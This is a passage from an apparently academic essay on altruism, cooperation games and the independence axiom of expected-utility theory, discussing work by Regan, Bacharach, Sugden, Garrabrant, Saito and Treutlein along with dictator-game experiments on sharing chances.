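This is 3 if nobody cooperates and 4 if everybody does, but it falls to a minimum of 2.875 when u = 1/4. At this minimum, a small change in u makes no difference to welfare, so the altruists are indifferent and the population is in equilibrium. Since selfish people never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, at least a quarter of the population must be altruists to reach this equilibrium. The loss compared with no cooperation is about 4% in Game 2, and it reaches 20% in Hill and colleagues' example with R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20.

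These figures describe the worst equilibrium, which is unstable. If slightly more than a quarter of the people in Game 2 cooperate, every altruist wants to cooperate, and the population moves away from this equilibrium. The result shows that altruists can make a population worse off, but gives little reason to expect this to happen.

People may also not know how much others care. In Hashidate's model, each player knows her own altruism weight and has a belief about the other's. This belief affects her choice only through the probability q that the other will cooperate. She cooperates if her own weight reaches a cutoff, which in Game 2 is (3 − 2q)/(2 + 2q). The cutoff is 3/2 when she is sure the other will defect and 1/4 when she is sure the other will cooperate.

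Suppose people's weights are spread evenly between 1/4 and 3/2 and everyone knows this. If everyone expects cooperation, everyone's weight reaches the cutoff, so they all cooperate. If everyone expects defection, practically nobody's weight reaches it, so they all defect. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, though the payoffs are the same in both cases and people have the same correct information about how altruistic people are. This cannot happen in Game 1, where expecting more cooperation raises the cutoff instead of lowering it.

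Universal defection is the less robust of the two equilibria in this example. If people expect 25% to cooperate, 40% have weights above the cutoff and so cooperate. If they expect 40%, 57% do, and so on until everyone cooperates. Universal defection therefore lasts only while everyone is certain of it. It is more robust when everyone has a weight of exactly 1, since it then survives any expected rate of cooperation below 1/4. Cooperation can also be fragile. Hashidate finds that a player who distrusts her own estimate of other people's altruism, and guards against error by assuming a worse case, may defect even though the estimate favours cooperating.

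### Caring too much

In Game 3, altruists with weights above 3/2 cooperate whatever they expect the other to do. With α = 2, a player gets a utility of 6 instead of 5 by cooperating with a cooperator, and 10 instead of 9 by cooperating with a defector. Both therefore cooperate and get payoffs of 2, when they would have got 3 if both had defected, so they do worse even by their own standard, each getting a utility of 6 instead of 9.

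This case meets every condition of Almeida's test for collective self-defeat, including certainty. When payoffs are measured in utilities, the players face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, except that "cooperating" is now the tempting act.

Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, calls a game with the payoff order of Game 3, T > P > R > S, the altruist's dilemma. He explains that a prisoner's dilemma turns into one when the good that people produce by cooperating becomes worth less than their contributions. Egoists then have no dilemma, because they all defect and that is best for everyone. Altruists contribute because each would like the others to contribute. Heckathorn's own extended family had this problem with holiday presents. The senior relatives decided that the adults were spending too much on one another, so they had each adult draw a name from a hat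 and buy a gift only for that person.

Heckathorn's description fits only people who put others ahead of themselves. When mutual defection pays more than mutual cooperation, cooperating cannot be dominant for anyone with α at or below 1. But an α only slightly above 1 can be enough. Tilley imagines two players who give a weight of 0.45 to their own money and 0.55 to the other's. If both keep what they have, each ends up with $20. If both give, each ends up with $19. If only one gives, the giver has nothing and the keeper has $40. When the other player keeps, giving is worth 0.55 × 40 = 22 to a player and keeping is worth 20. When the other player gives, giving is worth 19 and keeping is worth 18. So both give, and each ends up with a dollar less than if both had kept. With equal weights, they would have had identical aims and no prisoner's dilemma.

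In *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, Szabó and Szolnoki (2011) simulated players on a square grid. Each player played a game with each of her four neighbours and could occasionally change her act, usually to one that raised her utility. Her utility weighted her own income by 1 − Q and her neighbours' by Q. In the extreme case of Q = 1, she cares only about her neighbours' income and acts exactly as an egoist would in a game with S and T swapped, so pure altruists can face the mirror image of egoists' problems. Szabó and Szolnoki call this the lovers' dilemma and illustrate it with Frohlich's 1974 retelling of Della and Jim's Christmas. Such lovers would do very well in Games 1 and 2 because they would always cooperate, but for the same reason they would get only 2 each in Game 3.

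With equal weights, the simulated population reached the highest total income whatever the payoffs, provided the players seldom made mistakes. The players could escape the trap in Game 2 because they started from random acts and could keep revising them. A player on the border between a group of cooperators and a group of defectors typically has two neighbours of each kind. She chooses as if the chance of cooperation were 1/2, well above the 1/4 she needs to cooperate in Game 2, so the cooperators spread. Two people who choose once, without seeing each other, cannot escape this way.

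Talking would not help the overgenerous pair in Game 3, because each would cooperate even if she knew that the other would not. They need an enforceable rule, like the family's limit of one gift each. Side payments also work, but here the defector makes the payment. A player with α = 2 likes giving money away, so she will defect if doing so lets her pay the other player a little more than 1. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 3.

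No single altruism weight guarantees the better outcome in all three games. In Game 2, only a weight above 3/2 makes cooperating dominant, so Almeida can say that some partial agents are certain to cooperate where impartial ones are not. But in Game 3, any weight above 3/2 makes both players worse off.

### Altruists with different aims

The players in Game 3 defeat their own aims because each cares most about the *other's* payoff, so they want different things. Tilley argues more generally that people who rank the outcomes in the same way as each other can never be in a prisoner's dilemma, because there the outcome one player likes best is the one the other likes least. People with different aims can be in one even if none of those aims is selfish. Parfit discussed parents who each give priority to their own child. All of them would do more for their children if each sometimes put another's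 child first.

Philanthropists can have the same problem. Suppose two donors each have one grant to make. One cares most about malaria and the other about rainforests, and both care somewhat about clean water. A grant to a donor's favourite cause is worth 3 to her and 0 to the other donor, and a grant for clean water is worth 2 to both. If both fund clean water, each gets 4. If both fund their favourites, each gets 3. If only one funds clean water, she gets 2 and the other gets 3 + 2 = 5. Whatever the other does, a donor gains 1 by funding her favourite, so both fund their favourites and clean water gets nothing.

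These numbers are already utilities and don't include either donor's comfort, so asking the donors to be less selfish would achieve nothing. A higher α would not help either, because α measures concern for the other *donor's* welfare, and these donors disagree about what is good for the world. If they had no second-best cause in common, they would lose nothing by choosing separately. But they do share one, and a conversation would leave each donor with the same reason to fund her favourite. They therefore need a contract, or a fund that takes both grants and spends them on clean water only if both arrive.

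### Is the maximising at fault?

Defenders of expected utility reply that these are failures of equilibrium selection or of information. In Game 2, a player is right to defect if she expects the other to defect, and to cooperate if she expects the other to cooperate. The players ended up with 3 each because their beliefs were pessimistic, and maximising expected utility didn't require those beliefs.

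This reply rebuts the charge that altruists who maximise separately are certain to defeat their own aims in Game 2. Almeida himself accepts that agents with the same impartial aims are never *certain* to reach a bad outcome among themselves.

It is harder to say what information the players lack. They know the payoffs, each other's weights and that both are rational. Neither knows what the other will do, but both are trying to answer the same question in the same way. They will be right whether both expect cooperation or both expect defection, so all the facts about the game and the instruction to maximise do not determine which option they should choose.

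A defender might add the rule that a player with no idea what the other will do gives each act a probability of 1/2. In Game 2 with α = 1, cooperating then has an expected utility of 6.5 and defecting 5.5, so both players cooperate. Hayward notes that many game theorists reject this reasoning, some because it starts by giving the other player a 1/2 chance of cooperating and ends by concluding that she will certainly cooperate. The rule also no longer leads to cooperation in Game 2 when the players care less about each other. With α = 1/2, defecting has an expected utility of 4.75 and cooperating 4.25.

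Hayward's main objection is that even odds give the wrong answer in Henry's case, where reform needs so many people that half of them would not be enough. Whether the answer is wrong also depends on how much reform is worth. Suppose reform succeeds only if at least eight of ten altruists work for it. If each of the others has an even chance of joining, one altruist's effort makes the difference only when exactly seven of the other nine join, which has a probability of about 7%. She should choose charity unless reform is worth more than about fourteen times what she could achieve by donating. Hayward's objection therefore holds for many large groups, but not all.

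Another possible addition is salience. Mutual cooperation stands out as the best outcome for both players, so each might expect the other to aim for it. Hayward answers that salience can only break ties, and that Henry and his peers have no tie to break because charity is already the better choice for each. But charity is better only for someone who expects too few of the others to work for reform, and whether to expect that is the point in dispute. In Game 2 neither act is better until the player has some belief about the other, so Hayward's argument gives no reason to disregard salience there. Salience may well guide real people to the better outcome, but it is an assumption about how they form expectations and does not follow from the axioms or from their concern for each other.

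In the cases with dominant acts, better beliefs would change nothing. A defender can say of Game 3 that a weight above 3/2 is foolish, and that the rule only served foolish aims efficiently. The defender cannot say this of the two donors, whose aims are ordinary. Even if they knew everything about each other, including what the other was about to do, separate maximisation would still leave each with 3 when both could have had 4.

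## The view that caring about fair chances conflicts with the axioms

The altruists' problems in the previous section arose from other people's choices. Even when an altruist chooses alone, her preferences can conflict with expected-utility theory if she cares about people's chances as well as their results.

Mark Machina gave the best-known example in 1989, and Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012) retell it in *Dictating the Risk*. A mother has two children and one indivisible treat. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Peter Diamond had used a similar case in 1967 against John Harsanyi, whose axioms imply that a planner should maximise a sum of people's utilities. Diamond objected that such a planner would be indifferent between giving one person the good for certain and giving two equally deserving people an even chance of it.

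Let D be the outcome in which the daughter gets the treat and S the outcome in which the son does. Then

EU(toss) = ½u(D) + ½u(S), which cannot exceed the larger of u(D) and u(S).

Since the mother is indifferent between the children, u(D) = u(S), and the coin toss has the same value as either outcome. The axioms therefore allow her to toss a coin, but not to prefer the toss to choosing a child directly.

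She violates the independence axiom. She likes D and S equally, so under independence she must also be indifferent between a half-and-half mix of D with D and a half-and-half mix of S with D. The first mix is just D, and the second is the coin toss. Independence therefore requires her to like the toss exactly as much as giving the treat to her daughter, but she likes it more.

Whatever the parent does, one child gets a treat and the other gets nothing, so a utility function that depends only on outcomes can never favour the coin toss. This would still be true if she were more altruistic or hated inequality.

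People who toss coins might only be breaking ties, rather than strictly preferring to toss. A mother whose preference for tossing is strict and continuous will accept a slightly smaller treat in order to toss for it, but someone merely breaking a tie will not. A fair toss might also make the losing child mind less. It would then improve the children's payoffs, and ordinary expected utility could recommend it. But Diamond's objection still applies if the children never learn how their mother decided.

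### Fair chances and fair results

Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, prove that the conflict also arises for someone with a stake of her own, and that a very weak concern for fair chances is enough to cause it. Each outcome here is a pair of payoffs, with the decision-maker's first. Suppose she likes (8, 5) at least as much as (7, 7), so when the outcome is certain, she wouldn't give up 1 to give the other person 2. Now suppose a coin toss yields (1000, 0) on heads, and she must choose the outcome on tails. She may well choose (7, 7) over (8, 5), because the other person already faces an even chance of getting nothing.

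This violates independence, because heads leads to the same result whichever she picks. The altruism weight α from earlier sections can't capture her preference either. If she likes (8, 5) at least as much as (7, 7), then α is at most 1/2, so she can't strictly prefer (7, 7) on tails.

Fudenberg and Levine apply this result to five leading models of social preference, including Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model, in which people dislike being behind others and, less strongly, being ahead of them. These models assign scores to outcomes that are certain, so an economist has to extend them to use them for gambles. If she takes the expected value of the scores, independence holds but the concern for fair chances disappears.

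The agent could instead calculate each person's expected payoff and score those. A coin toss for one prize then counts as equal, but the model doesn't account for fairness in results. For example, one toss might give both people 1 on heads and 0 on tails, while another gives 1 to exactly one of them. Each person's expected payoff is 1/2 in both cases, so the model ranks the tosses equally, although many people would prefer the first, where both get the same payoff.

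Fudenberg and Levine prove that someone who wants to share another person's fate, and doesn't care about heads or tails in themselves, cannot rank gambles over her own payoff without considering how they correlate with the other person's. Suppose the other person gets 1 on heads and 0 on tails. She then prefers to get her own 1 on heads. If we swap the other person's payoffs, she prefers to get it on tails, even though she is choosing between the same two gambles over her own payoff.

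Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, combines the two kinds of fairness in one formula. He imagines a man who finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl. The man can go secretly and feel guilty, or he can tell his brother and suggest a coin toss, in which case he will feel envy if he loses. Saito scores each certain result as Fehr and Schmidt do:

U = own payoff − e × (how far the other is ahead) − g × (how far the other is behind),

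where e measures envy and g guilt. The value of a gamble is then

V = δ × (U of the expected payoffs) + (1 − δ) × (the expected value of U).

The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fair chances. If the ticket is worth 1, going secretly has a value of 1 − g. The toss gives both brothers an expected payoff of 1/2, so the first part of the formula contributes δ/2. The second part contributes (1 − δ)(1 − g − e)/2, because he is equally likely to end up guilty or envious. The toss is better when

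δ > (1 + e − g)/(e + g).

With e = 1 and g = 0.6, the values Fehr and Schmidt assumed for 30% of people, going secretly is worth 0.4. The toss is worth −0.3 to someone who cares only about fair results and 0.5 to someone who cares only about fair chances. Someone who cares about both prefers the toss only if δ is above 0.875. If g is below 1/2, no δ is high enough. So on this model, anyone who would toss for a ticket would also split a sum of money equally.

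Saito's model keeps part of the independence axiom. Mixing each of two gambles with an outcome that gives everyone the same payoff never changes how the person ranks them, because this cannot change who is ahead on average. The model violates the full axiom whenever δ is above zero and the person feels any envy or guilt.

### Do people share chances as well as money?

In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide money with a passive recipient. Several experimenters have replaced the money with chances of winning it. Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni, whose result Saito reports, let 60 people keep one euro, donate it to the Red Cross, or randomise equally between the two, and 25% chose to randomise. This is weak evidence against independence, because someone indifferent between keeping and donating the euro could randomise without breaking any axiom.

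Krawczyk and Le Lec ran a more informative experiment with 128 participants in Amsterdam in 2007, published as *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk* and reprinted in Le Lec's *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019). Each dictator divided ten tokens between themselves and another player. In one condition, each token was worth a tenth of a money prize. In the "noncompetitive" and "competitive" conditions, each token gave its holder a 10% chance of winning a prize. The noncompetitive condition used separate draws for the two players, so both could win. In the competitive condition, exactly one player won.

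The competitive condition is like the mother's problem, except that the dictator is one of the children. With equal prizes of €20, either she wins and the other person gets nothing, or the reverse. If she cares only about results and prefers to be the winner, she should keep every token, but if she cares only about fair chances, she should give away as many as in the noncompetitive condition.

About half the dictators were completely selfish. Among the 35 who gave at least one token in the money condition, the average gift with equal prizes was 2.43 tokens when they were sharing money, 1.98 when they were sharing noncompetitive chances and 1.34 when they were sharing competitive chances. The competitive average is well above zero, so a concern for results alone doesn't explain it. It is also lower than the noncompetitive average, which counts against a concern for chances alone, though the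 difference is only just significant (p = 0.05). When Le Lec and Krawczyk classified these 35 people by their choices across all the prizes, 32% clearly cared about chances, 15% clearly cared about results, 25% fitted both descriptions and 28% fitted neither.

They concede that some dictators may have given a token or two just to make a good impression, since the recipient learned what the dictator had chosen. Brock and colleagues' experiment with 152 University of Maryland students avoids this problem because recipients learned only their own final earnings. When dictators divided 100 tokens of money, they gave 21 on average. When each token was a 1% chance of a $10 prize that exactly one player would win, they gave 18 on average, which was not significantly different, and 43% of them gave something. A wish to look generous to the recipient cannot explain these gifts, though dictators may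 still have wanted to think well of themselves.

Brock and colleagues also concluded that a concern for fair chances does not fully explain giving. Dictators gave less when they kept money for certain but each token they gave away provided only a chance of money for the recipient, even though the expected payoffs were the same as in the ordinary game. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment also called *Dictating the Risk*, doubt that this conclusion follows. A risk-averse dictator may think that a 1% chance of $10 is worth less to the recipient than ten cents, and a dictator can be selfish without anyone knowing when a lottery hides the choice. Freundt and Lange (2017) agree that risk aversion may matter a great deal and that models of fair chances have usually assumed there is none.

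This dispute is about whether people care about fair results *in addition to* fair chances. Neither side denies that many people share their chances of a prize that only one person can win, and this behaviour conflicts with independence.

### Agents who stand for several parties

The evidence so far concerns what people do, but Scott Garrabrant argues that agents who act for several parties *should* reject independence. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant 2022) groups together methods that maximise a geometric average, which for two people with equal weight is equivalent to maximising the product of their expected utilities.

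His example is a married couple who must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job. Since the plan already favours Bob so heavily, they also agree to go to Atlanta if he doesn't. The following utilities, which are not Garrabrant's, produce this pattern:

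| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 80% California (10 for Bob, 1 for Alice), otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.2 | 9.84 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1 | 8.8 |

The couple who multiply their utilities prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer Atlanta when each city is mixed with the same chance of California, which directly violates independence. A couple who added their utilities would choose Boston in both cases. The couple who multiply also behave like Machina's mother when California is not available. They prefer a lottery with a 5/6 chance of Boston and a 1/6 chance of Atlanta to either city for certain, because the product of their expected utilities is higher, at 4.08.

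The averaging over *people* violates the independence axiom. Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* instead recommends taking a geometric average over a gamble's possible outcomes. For positive quantities, this is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm, which is an ordinary expected utility and so satisfies independence.

One objection is that someone could exploit the couple. Once Bob has failed to get the job, they simply have to choose between Atlanta and Boston, and a stranger could offer to switch them to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they keep to the plan they made before they knew about the job. Alice accepted that plan partly because it gave her Atlanta if Bob didn't get the job.

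One reader of the sequence answered that both could do better if Bob got Boston and compensated Alice, but Garrabrant had assumed that the couple could not make an efficient side payment. Other readers objected that he describes a rule for settling disputes, and that calling it the couple's "preference" could cause confusion. This objection seems right for a couple, who have two sets of preferences and an agreement, but less clearly right for a single person with conflicting aims, to whom Garrabrant would also apply the idea.

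Another reader described two AI systems, one that wants at least 60% of the universe to become paperclips and one that wants at least 60% to become staples. They could fight or hand everything over to a joint successor. If the successor maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is slightly more likely to succeed, so the system with the other goal will refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that chose the goal by a coin toss, but an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to prefer a toss. Another reply in the discussion was that the two systems could toss the coin first and then build a successor that maximises the winner's utility. The successor would satisfy every axiom, and the fairness would lie in the agreement that created it. This works whenever the parties can agree on a toss beforehand, but it doesn't help the mother, who is deciding whether to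 toss a coin.

### Redescribing the outcome

The main defence of independence is that Machina's example describes the mother's options too coarsely. "The daughter gets the treat" covers two different outcomes, one in which she wins it in a fair draw and one in which her mother just gives it to her. In the second, the son has a reason to complain. The philosopher John Broome defended this kind of redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991).

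Suppose the mother assigns a utility of 1 to either child's winning the treat in a fair toss and 0.8 to giving it to either child outright. The toss has an expected utility of 1, so she can prefer it to giving the treat outright without breaking any axiom. The earlier argument against her fails because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two outright gifts. One of Garrabrant's readers defended independence in the same way, by including in the description of each outcome whether Bob got the job offer.

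It is reasonable to include how an outcome came about in its description, since people do care about this. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes preferences over every lottery on the outcomes, including one in which "the daughter wins the treat in a fair draw" is certain. A draw that she is certain to win isn't fair, so the theorem requires the mother to have preferences about something impossible.

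The theory's predictions are also a problem. If a fair draw carries a fixed bonus, people should hold an even draw or none at all. Saito's model makes nearly the same prediction for people who feel more envy than guilt, who should give away either half of the chances or nothing. But the dictators in Krawczyk and Le Lec's experiment often gave one, two or three tokens out of ten, which left the recipient with much less than an even chance.

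To accommodate those choices, the defender must let the value of winning depend on the odds. Let V(p) be how much the mother likes giving her daughter a chance p of the treat, and let this also be the utility of either child's winning it at those odds. Then

EU = p × V(p) + (1 − p) × V(p) = V(p).

This works for any V, including that of a mother who is fond of a 37% chance. The axioms no longer rule out any preference about the odds, so Hodgson's charge of emptiness now has real force even when the question is what she should do. Broome guards against this by distinguishing two outcomes only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. That excludes the fondness for 37%, but it relies on a theory of what is reasonable to care about, and the axioms contribute very little.

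A further difficulty arises once the coin has landed in the daughter's favour. Her brother argues that their mother should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat. If the mother agrees every time her daughter wins, she may toss many times before either child gets the treat, and if each toss costs her a penny, she loses money in the way that money-pump arguments for the axioms describe. A sensible mother refuses to toss again and tells her son that he has already had his chance.

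Saito's formula gives the wrong answer here if a person applies it afresh after the toss. Suppose the man with e = 1 and g = 0.6, who cares only about fair chances, wins the toss. Keeping the ticket is then worth 0.4 to him and tossing again is worth 0.5, so he would want another toss.

Describing the outcome as "won in a fair draw" doesn't explain why the mother should honour the first toss either. If she tosses again and the son wins, he has won in a fair draw too. Both outcomes have a utility of 1, so she is indifferent between honouring the first toss and holding another, and a little nagging could persuade her to toss again. To make her prefer keeping her word, the defender must lower the utility of giving the treat to a child who has already lost a toss. A mother could reasonably care about this, but the defender adds it only after deciding what a sensible mother would do.

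A mother who rejects independence can reach the same result by keeping to the plan she made before the toss, as Alice and Bob do. Either way, she has to take the first toss into account, and the daughter gets the treat.

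## The view that each should do their part in the best joint plan

Even if two players cannot talk before settling on a plan, as Alice and Bob could, each can work out which combination of acts would be best for the pair and then do their own part in it. On this view, altruists should first ask "what should we do?" and use the answer to decide what each of them does.

In Game 2, two players with α = 1 both want the largest total payoff, but if they maximise separately, each should simply match what she expects the other to do. Both players follow this rule if they both cooperate, and also if they both defect, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the first outcome to the second. Suppose the players instead rank the four joint plans rather than their individual acts. The total is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if neither does and 5 if only one does, so each can see that mutual cooperation is the best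 plan without predicting what the other will do.

Ranking plans by total payoff also selects mutual cooperation in Game 1 and mutual defection in Game 3. So two players who both carry out the plan with the largest total reach the better outcome in all three games, which no single altruism weight could guarantee.

Ethicists have long asked "what should we do?" Hayward observes that the early utilitarians cared mainly about social and political reform, and that a later tradition, from Henry Sidgwick to today's effective altruists, turned utilitarianism into a theory of how each individual should act.

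### Regan's cooperative utilitarianism

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, starts from two demands on any theory on which people should produce good results. The first is that anyone who follows the theory does the best she can, given how other people behave. The second is that if everyone follows it, they together produce the best result open to them. His main example has the same structure as Game 2. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and the result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. Act-utilitarianism, the rule that each person should choose the act with the best consequences in her circumstances, meets the first demand but fails the second, because Whiff and Poof both obey it when neither pushes.

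Peter Singer and others have suggested giving each participant an equal share of the credit for what a group achieves. Regan shows that this can lead people to join when they aren't needed and to stay out when they are. Suppose a project needs at least 60 of 100 people, and anyone who stays out can produce a benefit of 1 on her own. If the project would produce a benefit of 110 and 99 people have joined, the last person's share would be 1.1, so she joins although the project would succeed without her. If it would produce a benefit of 50 and only 59 have joined, the next person's share would be about 0.83, so she stays out and the group loses the benefit of 50.

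He then proves that no theory of the usual kind, which only picks out certain acts as right given what other people do, can meet both demands. Suppose that the other player in Game 2 defects. To meet the first demand, the theory must count only defecting as right, since a total of 6 is better than 5. The same applies to the other player, so if both defect, both have acted rightly according to the theory. Yet the total is 6 when it could have been 8, so the theory fails the second demand. A simple rule such as "always cooperate" meets the second demand but fails the first, because anyone who follows it against a defector lowers the total from 6 to 5.

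A theory that meets both demands must therefore ask people for more than the right act. Regan's theory, cooperative utilitarianism, asks each person to follow a procedure:

1. Be ready to do your part in the best plan for whoever else is willing to cooperate.
2. Work out which other people are willing, understand the situation and have identified the other cooperators correctly.
3. Work out how everyone else will behave.
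4. Find the best joint plan for the cooperators, given that behaviour.
5. Do your part in it.

If two people follow this procedure correctly in Game 2, they form a group of two and both cooperate. Someone who follows it against a committed defector forms a group of one, and her best plan is to defect. Regan calls the theory "adaptable", meaning that the people who satisfy it, however many they are, together produce the best result they can, given what everyone else does.

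Whether agents cooperate in Regan's sense depends on their motives and beliefs as well as their acts. If Whiff and Poof are both selfish, and both push because they misunderstand their own interests, they get the best result without cooperating.

The second step is the difficult one, because whether Ann counts as a cooperator depends partly on whether she has identified Ben correctly, and vice versa. In the full version, each person checks the others' reasoning, excludes anyone who has made a mistake and works out the plan again. Regan avoids circularity mainly by having people check only the steps that the others have already completed.

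The guarantee covers only people who carry out the procedure correctly, and trying to do so isn't enough. If Ann and Ben are both willing to cooperate but each believes the other isn't, both will defect in Game 2. The theory still improves on separate maximisation here, because Ann and Ben defect as a result of false beliefs about each other. When two separate maximisers defect because each expects the other to, their expectations are correct and neither has made an identifiable error.

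Regan admits that his theory can fail in another way. If a mad telepath will blow up Macy's should Whiff use the procedure, then using it is disastrous, however well Whiff and Poof coordinate their pushing. A theory that requires only acts avoids this problem but cannot meet both demands in Game 2, so Regan concludes that no theory guarantees the best results in every case. He prefers his own because coordination problems arise much more often than cases like the telepath's. The procedure ordinarily takes time and effort, and he suggests that in practice people use a rough version, estimating how many others are willing to cooperate without examining each one.

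### Team reasoning

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a similar idea, team reasoning, within game theory. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman 2018) describes a player who reasons this way as asking what *we* want and what she should do to play her part in achieving it.

The main test case for this view is the Hi-Lo game, in which two players get a good result if both choose "high", a worse one if both choose "low" and nothing if they choose differently. *Individual and Collective Agency* (Pacuit and Roy, 2010) uses a version in which two people each get 3 if both work hard, 1 if both do the minimum and 0 otherwise. Game 2 with α = 1 is the same game with 5 added to every utility.

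Altruism cannot help in a Hi-Lo game, because the players' payoffs are always equal and weighting them differently changes nothing. Gold and Colman conclude that a team reasoner both ranks outcomes by how good they are for the group and treats the group as the one choosing. They claim that Game 1 also becomes a Hi-Lo game when players weigh both payoffs equally, but this is a slip, because cooperating is then dominant. The change in how players rank outcomes is therefore enough in Game 1. In Game 2, full altruists need to treat the group as the one choosing.

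Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how someone comes to think as a member of a group. Bacharach considers it a psychological process: a person either sees the situation in terms of "we" or doesn't. He conjectured that people tend to see a game this way when one outcome is best for everybody. Sugden considers it a choice, though rationality does not require it. His definition of a team, which *What Is Team Reasoning?* reproduces, makes the team's existence depend on whether its members think they belong to it.

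Bacharach allowed for the possibility that some players never make the shift, and wrote ω for the probability that any given player does. Suppose Ann reasons as a team member in Game 2 and thinks that Ben does so with probability ω. If he doesn't, he defects. She compares two plans for anyone who reasons as a team:

- If the plan is to cooperate, the expected total is 8ω + 5(1 − ω) = 5 + 3ω.
- If the plan is to defect, the total is 6 whether or not Ben reasons as a team.

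Cooperating is the better plan if ω is above 1/3. With ω = 0.6, for example, Ann expects a total of 6.8 from cooperating.

A separate maximiser with α = 1 who expected team reasoners to cooperate would cooperate too at any ω above 1/4. She would take Ben's choice as given, so if he cooperates, her defecting makes the total 5. Ann's alternative to cooperating is a plan under which a team-reasoning Ben defects too, for a total of 6. But the separate maximiser would be equally justified in defecting if she expected team reasoners to defect. Ann cannot justify defecting by expecting them to defect, because the plan determines what team reasoners do.

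Ann's calculation is still too optimistic to use as a policy for pairs. Suppose two people had to choose a plan before either knew whether they would think as a team. The plan to cooperate gains 2 if both do, which has probability ω², and loses 1 if exactly one does, which has probability 2ω(1 − ω). It is worth adopting only if ω is above 1/2. With ω = 0.4, Ann expects a total of 6.2, but the average over many pairs would be 5.84, which is worse than if everyone defected. The figures differ because two people make Ann's calculation in a pair of team reasoners, but only one does in a mixed pair. So whether cooperating maximises the expected team payoff can depend on whether Ann takes into account that she is a team reasoner.

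### Exploitation by outsiders

In Game 1, a cooperator and a defector have a total payoff of 5, while two defectors have only 2. As Gold and Colman point out, Bacharach's team reasoner will therefore cooperate even if she is certain that the other player is not part of the team. She gets 0 and the other player gets 5. Anyone who wants the largest total and follows Regan's procedure will do the same. She hasn't failed by her own standard, since the total is 5 rather than 2, but egoists who can recognise players like her will gain a lot at their expense.

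This troubles Sugden, though it did not trouble Bacharach. In Sugden's version, people reason as a team only if they are assured that the others will too, and the plan must give each member more than she could guarantee herself alone. In Game 1, a player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, so no plan may leave her with 0. In Game 2, she can guarantee herself 3, and mutual cooperation gives her 4.

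The protection has two drawbacks. Assurance might come from a public announcement or an established convention, and players who meet once and cannot communicate may have neither. In later work, Sugden also accepts any convention that gives everyone more than they could guarantee alone. In a Hi-Lo game, this includes choosing "low", so his theory no longer singles out the best plan.

### Correlated choice

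An agent can also reach mutual cooperation without thinking of herself as part of a group, if she treats her own choice as evidence about the other player's. An evidential reasoner calculates each act's expected utility using the probabilities she would assign if she learned that she had chosen it.

Suppose an egoist in Game 1 thinks that, whichever choice she makes, the other player will make the same one with probability s. She expects 3s from cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s from defecting, so she cooperates if s is above 5/7. Two players who are sufficiently alike can therefore both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without being altruistic.

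Full altruists need much less similarity in Game 2. Let a be the probability that the other player cooperates if Ann does, and b the probability that he cooperates if she defects. She expects a total of 5 + 3a from cooperating and 6 − b from defecting, so she cooperates if

3a + b > 1.

A separate maximiser thinks her choice is no evidence about his, so for her a = b, and she cooperates if a is above the familiar 1/4. If Ann thinks b is only 0.05, she will still cooperate as long as a is above about 0.32.

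Gold and Colman report that most decision theorists consider this reasoning irrational because it mistakes correlation for causation. An egoist in Game 1 does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Her defecting may be a sign that he will defect too, but her cooperating would not change what he does. Full altruists in Game 2 have no dominant act, so the objection has less force there, though Ann's choice still doesn't affect Ben's. One reply is that two copies of the same program will choose alike, so one cannot defect while the other cooperates. That reply is weaker for two people who merely resemble each other.

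*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies this idea to agents who are too far away to communicate with or affect us. The universe may be large enough to contain many such agents who reason much as humans do but have different values. If we give some weight to their values, this is evidence that they give some weight to ours. Everyone could gain from this, because resources devoted to a single goal in one place tend to have diminishing returns.

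In his model, there are so many agents that each can ignore what she achieves locally for her own values. Whether a compromise is worthwhile depends on how common she thinks each set of values is. Suppose she thinks 30% of the others share her values and 70% have a rival set. Under the compromise, her values lose 2 units for every agent who shares them and gain 1 for every agent who doesn't. She expects an average gain of 0.7 and loss of 0.6 per agent, so the compromise is worthwhile. If the split were 40% and 60%, she would expect to gain 0.6 and lose 0.8, so it would not be. In one of Treutlein's examples, with two types and returns that grow as the square root of the resources spent, the gains from trade shrink roughly with the square of an agent's belief in the other type.

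Treutlein raises several doubts about his own model. To reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else, all the cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, but they cannot discuss the weights. They could rescale everyone's utilities to have the same variance and add them up, but this can leave some agents worse off than with no compromise. He suggests that they might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no deal. But these agents never bargain, so it is unclear what "no deal" means. A subgroup might also do better by breaking away. If the agents left out would respond by each pursuing only their own values, then in some cases, whichever compromise that improves on "no deal" is chosen, some subgroup would gain by leaving it.

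Correlation between agents' choices doesn't determine the plan either. Treutlein uses a kind of equilibrium in which each act is best given what it is evidence for. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, but so does any outcome that everyone prefers to an ordinary equilibrium. Agents who know that their choices are linked still have to work out which compromise the link applies to.

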